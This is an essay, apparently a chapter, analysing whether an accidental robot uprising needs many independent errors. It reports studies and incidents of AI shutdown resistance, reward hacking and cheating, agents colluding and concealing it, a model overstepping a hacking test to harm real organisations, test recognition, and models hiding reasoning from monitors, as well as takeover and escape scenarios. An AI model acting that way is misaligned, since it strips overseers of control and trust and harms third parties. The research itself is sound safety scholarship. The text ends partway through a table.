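AI developers increasingly rely on layers of protection too, because no single technique makes a model reliably safe. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much this strategy depends on the safeguards failing independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 1 time in 10, so nine of them would add no protection.

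Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. For example, some developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, while others propose having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Both methods rely on human judgement, so an AI good enough at fooling people might defeat both. Another condition is that a company may be unwilling to accept the extra cost or poorer performance that safety requires. This could weaken almost any safeguard, much as commercial pressure did at Boeing.

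Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though not all. Their analysis is theoretical and includes no measured failure rates. It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additional layers because these work differently. They would often prioritize a technique that fails in unusual circumstances over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

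*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that different models make the same mistakes. It covers the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

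Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably cluster on them too. For safety, though, it hardly matters why two systems make the same mistake. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A robot maker that bought the two best models on the market, one to control the robots and the other to check them, might therefore get less protection than it expected.

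Kim and colleagues also tested using one model to mark another's answers. The marking model accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. According to their paper, Goel and colleagues likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves. If a robot's planner fails to recognise a dangerous situation, a similar model supervising the robot may well miss it too.

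Another of their experiments shows how misleading it can be to multiply rejection rates as if firms' decisions were independent. In the simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of the same applicants that they ranked highest. If the firms had chosen at random, an applicant's chance of rejection by all of them would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly selected language model to rank real CVs, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them were no doubt unsuitable by any standard, so the 20% doesn't reflect shared error alone. Even so, multiplying the 20 rejection rates would have underestimated the share of applicants rejected by every firm by a factor of about sixty.

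*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification and newer models than those Kim and colleagues studied. The 23 models each tried to write the missile program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in a million further cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the failures were independent.

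That ratio, 3.7, seems to show much less dependence than Knight and Leveson's ten. But one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Dependence was far stronger among programs written in the same language. The 17 Rust programs had 419 joint failures, when about five would be expected if failures were independent.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a certain size, and they calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would contain them. Changing the model or the programming language often made no difference. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

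Voting still helped, as it did with human programmers. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that a majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which made over 10,000 mistakes that no other program shared. In the worst groups, the majority was still wrong 419 times, because voting can't remove a mistake that most of the voters make.

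Shape of Code concludes from these results that AI companies may not need to make their programs nearly perfect if they can make sure that different models make different mistakes. That would be valuable for robots too, though Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models suggests that it won't happen by itself.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

Two different models may share some errors, but robots that run the same model share all of that model's errors. This matters because an uprising requires many robots. If each robot needed its own separate fault, many faults would have to occur together, and the sceptics would have another reason to think an uprising unlikely.

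Suppose that a company has 1,000 robots and that each has a 1% chance of developing a dangerous fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, about ten robots will develop one each year, and the chance of more than 30 doing so is less than one in a million. If the fault can arise only in the model that all the robots share, on average no robot will have it in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 will have it in the remaining year. The average is ten robots a year in both cases. A long record of few accidents would therefore not show whether the faults were independent or shared.

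Robot makers have commercial reasons to share components, which lets one design error affect many robots. A general model is expensive to train, so makers have reason to use it in as many machines as possible. Several manufacturers may buy the same model, sensors or computer chips. Updates that can repair every robot overnight can also damage them all as quickly if they are faulty. In Brooks's "cloud robotics", robots pool what they learn, so wrong lessons would spread along with right ones.

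A robot and its safeguards sometimes also depend on the same software. For example, DeepMind's planning model both directs a humanoid and determines when to halt it. A simple sensor that detects people without using that model would remove this shared dependence.

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree. Someone within wireless range could take control of one robot, which could then attack others nearby. Starting such an outbreak would be deliberate misuse, but the flaw itself was an accident. It shows that one design error can be present in both four-legged and humanoid machines, and that a fault in one robot can endanger others.

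A shared fault may not appear in every robot at once. Knight and Leveson's programs failed only on particular inputs, and robots in different homes will encounter different situations. A fault might therefore appear in one kitchen long before it affected the rest of the fleet, and the company could then correct every robot. It could also send each update to a few robots first. Uniformity makes testing easier because engineers can concentrate on one model instead of fifty. These precautions would work less well against a fault that appeared only when something affected the whole fleet, as when the taxis in Wuhan reportedly lost contact with their servers.

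### Christiano's cascade

Failures can also spread from one system to another. Engineers usually distinguish such a cascade from a common-cause failure, because the first failure causes the later ones instead of sharing a cause with them. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a cascade might lead to a catastrophe once companies and governments have automated much of their work.

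Christiano describes a "correlated automation failure" that starts with a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems respond badly and make the disturbance larger. Other systems then face conditions unlike those in their training and start to fail too. People panic, and the institutions that normally keep them working together break down. Society can't recover, because by then it can't manage without its machines.

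The many-errors argument is much weaker in this scenario, because nobody has to make a new mistake at each stage. The engineers who built the hundredth system may have designed it well for the conditions they expected, but the first failures changed those conditions. Christiano offers this scenario as an illustration and admits that any precise account of a catastrophe is very unlikely to be right.

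A cascade of breakdowns would not in itself be an uprising, however many people it killed, because the machines would not be resisting people. If delivery robots blocked the roads while automated power stations shut down, it would be a fleet failure like the one in Wuhan, but on a huge scale, even if people could not repair the damage for years.

Christiano's scenario goes further because some of its systems seek influence. They behave well while that is the best way to gain influence, but stop doing what people intended once they can gain more from the collapse than from cooperating. Christiano considers this the main difference from an ordinary accident. Afterwards, people still face powerful, influence-seeking systems that are probably too sophisticated to remove.

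It is debatable whether such systems would welcome a collapse. The most influential ones would have the most to lose, so they might try to prevent it and monitor one another. In this part of the story, the systems respond alike because of their aims, and evidence about dust, geometry and sales pressure can't show what those aims would be.

In the discussion under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman complained that its wording misled people into imagining a takeover without robot armies. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of the scenario, but he expected people to lose control before robots could defeat a united humanity. He did not think it really mattered whether there was a literal robot army, and he thought it accurate to imagine military leaders issuing an order that nothing obeys.

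Robots might ignore an order because they are pursuing aims of their own, which would be an uprising, or because they have lost their connection, which would be a breakdown. For the first few hours, the people giving the orders might not be able to tell which had happened. A breakdown could also make an uprising easier, because the same power cut or network failure might disable the remote off-switches and keep technicians from reaching the machines.

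## Whether one wrong goal would bring about the other conditions

A wrong goal might bring about the other conditions by giving a machine reasons to protect itself, gather resources, get round the off-switch and hide what it is doing. An uprising would then require only one design error, rather than the several that sceptics count. This argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Philosophers dispute how much follows from the thesis, and several groups have tested whether AI models behave as it predicts.

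### Omohundro's chess robot

In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro explains the thesis with a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Nobody has given it a fear of death or a wish for power, and its goal does not include people's safety.

Suppose a chess-playing robot can predict the results of its actions and always picks the one that should bring the most wins. If someone unplugs it, it will never win another game, so it has a reason to stay plugged in. With more money and computing power it could play more games and play them better, so it has a reason to acquire both, and no reason to care who owns them. If its owners would unplug it for planning this, it has a reason to hide its plans. The reasoning is nearly the same for a robot that cleans floors or delivers parcels. Omohundro (2016),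 in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, writes that his nine-year-old nephew can explain the idea to friends, though adults at his lectures have screamed at him.

If the reasoning is right, the same fault would produce a survival instinct and useless fail-safes, which are separate items on Singer's list, as well as the surprise on his other list. Singer expected armies to leave out a survival instinct, but the chess robot acquires the equivalent without anyone putting it in. Its goal also gives it a reason to learn to repair itself, but doesn't make it able to. Robots' dependence on human technicians, the sceptics' strongest point, is therefore as much of an obstacle as before.

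Whether the robot acts on these reasons depends on its chances of success. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 games if nobody ever unplugs it, and there is a 20% chance that someone will unplug it tomorrow. If it does nothing, it can expect 8,000 wins. If it tries to disable the plug, it succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise its owners scrap it at once, so it can expect 10,000*p* wins. Resisting is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is more than 0.8. A weak robot with this goal would do as it was told, and people might discover the problem only when the robot had become strong enough to resist. The goal's time limit also matters, because a robot that wanted only to win one game by noon would have no reason to resist being unplugged at one o'clock.

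Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects a system to act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them". Much of the later dispute is about how often something would contradict them.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and a set of actions that move an agent between them, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns at least as much reward as any other rule.

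A small example shows how the proof works. A robot can let people switch it off for ever, or it can stay on and settle in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. Its reward depends only on which of these four states it ends up in. If a reward function gives "off" the highest number, swapping that number with the kitchen's produces a new function, under which the robot should stay on and go to the kitchen. Swapping it with the garden's or the garage's produces two more. So for every goal that favours being switched off, three favour staying on. If someone assigned the rewards at random, staying on would be optimal three times in four, or 99 times in 100 if the robot had 99 places to go.

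Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot stuck in the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A robot that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1). Turner and colleagues prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open. Many environments in which someone can switch the agent off or destroy it have these symmetries.

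The theorem rests on strong assumptions, including that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent plans perfectly. The result about heading for a larger choice of final states applies to an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent that cares only about its next step is equally likely to go towards few options or many. They make no claim about when real AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

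"Most reward functions" also has an unusual meaning here, because it counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Engineers don't give every rearrangement equal weight when they choose a goal. A company that rewards its robots for stopping when told to has deliberately picked a goal from the minority. The theorem shows that this minority is small in many environments, but not how often engineers trying to choose a goal from it will fail.

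Real models are not perfect planners either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the result to many imperfect ways of making decisions. It mainly requires the decision-maker to be *retargetable*, meaning that changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards many different outcomes. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power for most reward functions insofar as they optimise the reward they trained on. That condition may not hold, because training might instead leave a model with a collection of habits that happened to earn reward, and it is harder to say what those habits would lead to.

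### Whether a drive for power has to be built in

In 2019 the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued, much as Whitby and Oliver had, that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. In their view, the drive evolved in some animals, including us, and machines would have it only if people built it in. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), the journalist Glyn Moody makes a related complaint about that year's news coverage. He calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, though he finds the incidents behind the headlines worrying.

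Turner and colleagues cite LeCun and Zador's objection and offer their theorem partly as a reply. The robot in the example above stays on without any built-in drive to do so. But LeCun and Zador could fairly answer that someone still has to build in a long-term goal and the single-mindedness to pursue it at any cost. A company might build in the long-term goal on purpose, because customers want robots that finish what they start, in which case only the single-mindedness would be a design error.

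In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what follows from rationality alone if an agent's desires are picked at random. Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that leave more options later. The first bias arises partly because a gamble is worth the average of its prizes, which can't be more than the best prize. Gallow thinks these biases support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. A preference for more options gives an agent some reason to avoid being switched off, but an agent can have that preference without going to war to satisfy it.

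Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is in dispute. If it exists, a robot with a wrong goal would have a reason to resist engineers who tried to correct it. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that has dropped a goal is no longer required to pursue it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the existing accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal can't support a dangerous form of convergence.

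### From useful power to catastrophe

A sceptical blog post from a Utrecht University project, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), summarises Omohundro's worry as the idea that a machine's goals will always justify its means. Most people have goals that money would help with, and few of them rob banks. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this comparison to separate three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often run together:

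- power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power;
- they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent might likewise find power useful but decide that seeking it would harm people too much. He argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal argument establishes the third claim, the one a catastrophe requires.

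He also notes that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A system is dangerous only if it gives far too little weight to people's control over their own future. Most recorded failures involve simple systems. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so that it could not see them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

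Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a superintelligent system that is told to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which refused and explained why the plan was wrong. He concludes that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would take its instructions so crudely.

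This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an advanced AI would misunderstand what people mean. But an AI can correctly answer whether an action is harmful and still take it, as happened in July 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that internet access was on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

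Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

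So a model's good answers to moral questions are weaker evidence about its conduct than Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o suggests. Still, overstepping the limits of a hacking test is very different from seeking permanent control over humanity, and Thorstad is right to ask for an argument that connects the two. His criticism is a reason to lower the invented figures in the earlier worked example, both the 10% chance of a wrong goal and the 50% chance of each consequence, but it does not show that the conditions are independent.

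### Russell's machine that is unsure of its goal

Omohundro's robot is certain of its goal, and Russell sees this certainty as the basic mistake. He proposes machines that aim to give people what they want but are unsure what that is. If a person reaches for the off-switch, such a machine can infer that it is probably about to do something unwanted.

Russell and three colleagues worked through the idea as a small game. Suppose that a household robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of helping its owner by 10 units and a 40% chance of harming the owner by 10. (The numbers are invented.) If it acts at once, the expected benefit is

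0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it switches itself off, the benefit is 0. But it can also propose the action and leave the switch working. An owner who knows what is best will then allow a helpful action and stop a harmful one, so the expected benefit is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Leaving the switch alone is the best choice, and the robot makes it for the sake of its own goal. This holds for any probabilities and pay-offs. If *U* is the unknown benefit of acting and E means the average over the robot's uncertainty, then

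E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting for a well-informed owner, and the right side is the value of the better of the robot's other two choices.

A robot has an incentive to wait for its owner's decision only if it doubts that its action will help. The incentive also depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice a share *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is less than the 2 from acting without waiting once *e* is above 0.4. A robot that judged its owner to be very drunk might therefore have a reason to ignore the switch, and it might be wrong about that. Engineers could also make a mistake about what the robot should treat as evidence of people's wishes, and it would then defer to the wrong thing.

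If the proposal worked, a robot with this kind of goal would have less reason to resist the off-switch, hide its plans or conspire with other robots, so one good decision would make each of several conditions unlikely. The sceptics would then be right that an uprising was very improbable, but the reason would be the sound goal rather than the need for many separate errors to coincide.

### Tests of whether models allow a shutdown

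Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies the dangers of AI agents, has tested whether language models will let someone switch them off in the middle of a task. The models differed widely, and some interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told not to (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*).

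The results also depended on how strongly and clearly the researchers worded the instruction, and on where they put it. To the researchers' surprise, models were consistently less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers normally set the rules, than in the user's message. A company that put "always allow shutdown" in its robots' system prompt might therefore get less protection than it expected.

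Palisade Research then tested a physical robot in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*. A language model used a robot dog's camera and movement commands to patrol a room. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would turn the dog off on its next action. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

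With only ten trials, the true rate for the real dog could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the experiment doesn't show that real robots resist less than simulated ones. The button also worked through software the model could access, unlike the power relay on an older factory machine.

A team at Google DeepMind thinks that unclear instructions explain this kind of result. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, examines one of Palisade's test environments and the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while working in it. The model was making a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the model no longer resisted.

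This is strong evidence against a survival instinct, but it fits instrumental convergence rather well. The chess robot also resists only because it has a task to finish. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mistake was an instruction that left unclear whether finishing the task or allowing shutdown mattered more. Engineers can easily correct that once they know about it, but a busy developer could easily make the same omission without noticing, and it was enough by itself to produce resistance. Palisade's simulated dog sometimes resisted despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, though that is not quite the same as an instruction to put shutdown first.

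### Bad behaviour that spreads to other tasks

Faults can also arise together without one being a means to another. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security holes and did not mention them. When the researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes gave malicious advice or declared that AI should enslave people. It gave answers like these about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

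Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. They also tried training in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model did not turn malicious. The effect seems to depend on whether the examples show an assistant deceiving its user, as if the model had learned a general character from a narrow habit. A robot maker could get the same result by accidentally rewarding one kind of dishonesty in training.

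Cheating has had similar effects. Developers train many models by rewarding them for results, and a model can sometimes earn the reward by passing the check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, mentions Anthropic's August 2026 research, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

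Cheating can also spread between agents, which matters because an uprising needs many machines. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents, running on six leading models, could see a shared record of their teammates' work. In the first round, when the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated.

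The cheating also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a different problem and an empty record, and 70% of those that had earlier seen cheating succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These agents started out no worse than the others, so many robots in a fleet could misbehave without a separate fault in each one. However, the agents were cheating on automated checks, and an agent that readily copies a trick for passing a test might not copy an attack on a person.

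An incident in July 2026 combined several of the sceptics' conditions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, began to cooperate on fooling a test's automatic scorer and looked for ways to disguise what they had done. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which grew out of the effort to understand the scorer. The coordination, concealment and break-in all served the aim of getting a good score, so they did not each require a separate mistake.

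### How much cheating varies between models

Capable models cheat at very different rates, which suggests that misbehaviour may not be an unavoidable result of pursuing goals. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary that the model should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report this.

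| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra also did best at controlling a simulated humanoid, so a model can evidently be both capable and well behaved. Google DeepMind's three models range from 8% to nearly 63%, which suggests that a model's rate depends heavily on how its developer trains it, though the three may also differ in size and purpose.

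Clear instructions help too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. An explicit list of forbidden actions, with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. In a similar study by AISI, all five models sometimes cheated without being prompted to, and AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases. When the researchers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

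These results give the sceptics a better argument than independence does. Developers can make misbehaviour much rarer, and a robot maker can choose a model that behaves well. How rare it needs to be depends on the size of the fleet. If 1,000 robots each met one situation like those in Gray Swan's scenarios every day, a rate of 0.8% would mean about 8 cheats a day, and 62.8% would mean 628. Nearly all would be cheats like pushing dirt under the sofa. A low average rate is less reassuring about a fault that appears rarely but in every robot at once.

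### Models that recognise tests

The sceptics rely most on testing, since Shermer and others expect people to find and correct problems at each stage. But a test can detect a wrong goal only if the goal affects how the model behaves during the test. A model with a wrong goal may have a reason to behave well while people are checking it, as the chess robot does while it is too weak to resist.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of models have a wrong goal, and that a safety test passes 95% of sound models and 20% of those with a wrong goal. If a model passes, the chance that its goal is wrong falls from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose that models with a wrong goal recognise the test and behave well enough in it to pass 95% of the time, as sound models do. The chance is then still 10% after a pass, so passing gives no evidence about the model's goal. In that case the test fails because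 of the wrong goal, so its failure should not be counted as an independent error.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release evaluations, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's findings. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. In its own audit, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

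Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), offers a tentative measurement for a related model. peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an artificial situation that tempted it to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the situation was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A tester who announced the test to Fable 5.2 would have underestimated its cheating about fivefold. The model may have cheated less because it knew it was being tested or, more innocently, because the line reminded it of the rules, much as Kouremetis's instructions did. Either way, its behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

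This uncertainty also affects how to interpret the better behaviour of newer models. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested in their investigations of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why later models behaved better, which could be due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by deciding that its victims were simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was real.

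People can also monitor a model while it works by having another AI read its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. For example, 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematical problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can do more without writing leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching.

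AISI sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves, but it still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Turning many robots against people would probably take long reasoning, and robots moving about in public are much harder to hide than a few changes to a computer file.

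## Whether there is more than one route to an uprising

The sceptics' remaining premise is that an accidental uprising could happen in only one way. If they have overlooked another, their estimate of 1 in 10,000, which multiplies four errors at 10% each, covers only part of the risk. A single extra route that needed only one or two errors would raise the risk a great deal, while two or three that each needed four unlikely errors would add little.

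### Sotala's alternatives

Critics often object that stories of AI takeover require every event in a chain to happen. In the blog series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Kaj Sotala replies that several paths lead to the danger and any one of them could be enough.

He starts with how a general AI, one that can do most kinds of intellectual work, could become powerful enough to threaten humanity. This could happen suddenly. If computers improve faster than software, whoever finds the right algorithm might immediately be able to run thousands or millions of AIs. AIs might also design cleverer AIs or faster computers to run on, and each generation would speed up the next. Or power could shift gradually, as companies give one job after another to machines that are cheaper or better than people.

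A powerful AI might still be harmless if people kept it confined, so another post in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* lists ways it could get free. It could escape by tricking someone or exploiting a security flaw. Its owners could also release it. A company might do this because its competitors' AIs already run their businesses, a researcher because confinement seems cruel or the AI seems safe, and a dying person because even a dangerous AI might find a cure. Even a confined AI could end up in charge if people followed its advice faithfully enough.

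Sotala's military examples are the closest to robots. He cites a report that the US military wanted to move its operators from "in the loop", where a robot needs a human order before it uses lethal force, to "on the loop", where people only supervise and step in if something goes wrong. With some missile-defence systems, operators already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Other robots detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. Sotala argues that once the soldiers trust such a robot, giving it a gun merely removes the formality of having a person pull the trigger.

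These examples are a problem for the sceptics because a machine can gain autonomy without anyone making a mistake. An army that gives its operators less time to decide knowingly accepts a risk in return for speed. This route therefore needs fewer mistakes than one in which a robot has to escape its controls.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala relaxes two more of the sceptics' conditions. An AI might need only one "crucial capability", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or manipulating people, instead of having to be cleverer than people at everything. How good it had to be would depend on people's defences. It might also act before it was sure to win. Sotala distinguishes a *decisive strategic advantage*, which would let an AI dominate the world completely, from a *major strategic advantage*, which would let it cause a catastrophe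 that killed at least ten million people. An AI with rivals might act early, despite poor chances, because its chances would be even worse if a rival acted first.

Omohundro's chess robot illustrates this. In the earlier example, it had a reason to resist being unplugged only if its chance of success was above 80%. If a rival AI was about to seize its computers, doing nothing might be worth only 1,000 of a possible 10,000 wins, so resisting would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 10%. But people would find it easier to defeat machines that attacked too soon. In the scenario Sotala calls "The wars of the desperate AIs", people contain the machines, though only after catastrophic damage. That would be a disaster, but it would not count as an uprising because people stop it in the end.

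Sotala writes that people have to deal with every path, not just one. This is true of the ways an AI could get free. However, a free AI can't take over unless it has both a dangerous capability and the wish to use it. His scenarios still require several conditions, though each condition can be met in several ways. If people made any one condition impossible, they would block every scenario that depends on it.

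### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A standard engineering tool for dangers of this mixed kind is the *fault tree*, a diagram with the event to be avoided, called the top event, at the top and its causes below. An AND gate means that the event above it happens only if all the causes below it happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, give the example of two pumps that send water to a reactor through a single valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed, or if both pumps fail. These are the fault tree's two *minimal cut sets*, a term that gives "route" an exact meaning. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event (here, the loss of water), but only if every failure in it happens.

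A complicated tree can hide a short route. Let A and B stand for the failures of the two pumps and C for the failure of the valve. Vesely and colleagues work through a tree that amounts to

(A or B or C) and (C or (A and B)).

The gate at the top is an AND, which suggests that no single failure could be enough. But C appears on both sides, so C alone satisfies both. The whole expression reduces to

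C or (A and B),

which describes the pumps and the valve.

Vesely and colleagues' longer example is a tank that bursts if its pump runs for more than 60 seconds. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it if the pressure switch fails. The fault tree has five minimal cut sets, and they calculate the probability of each assuming that the parts fail independently.

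| What fails | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
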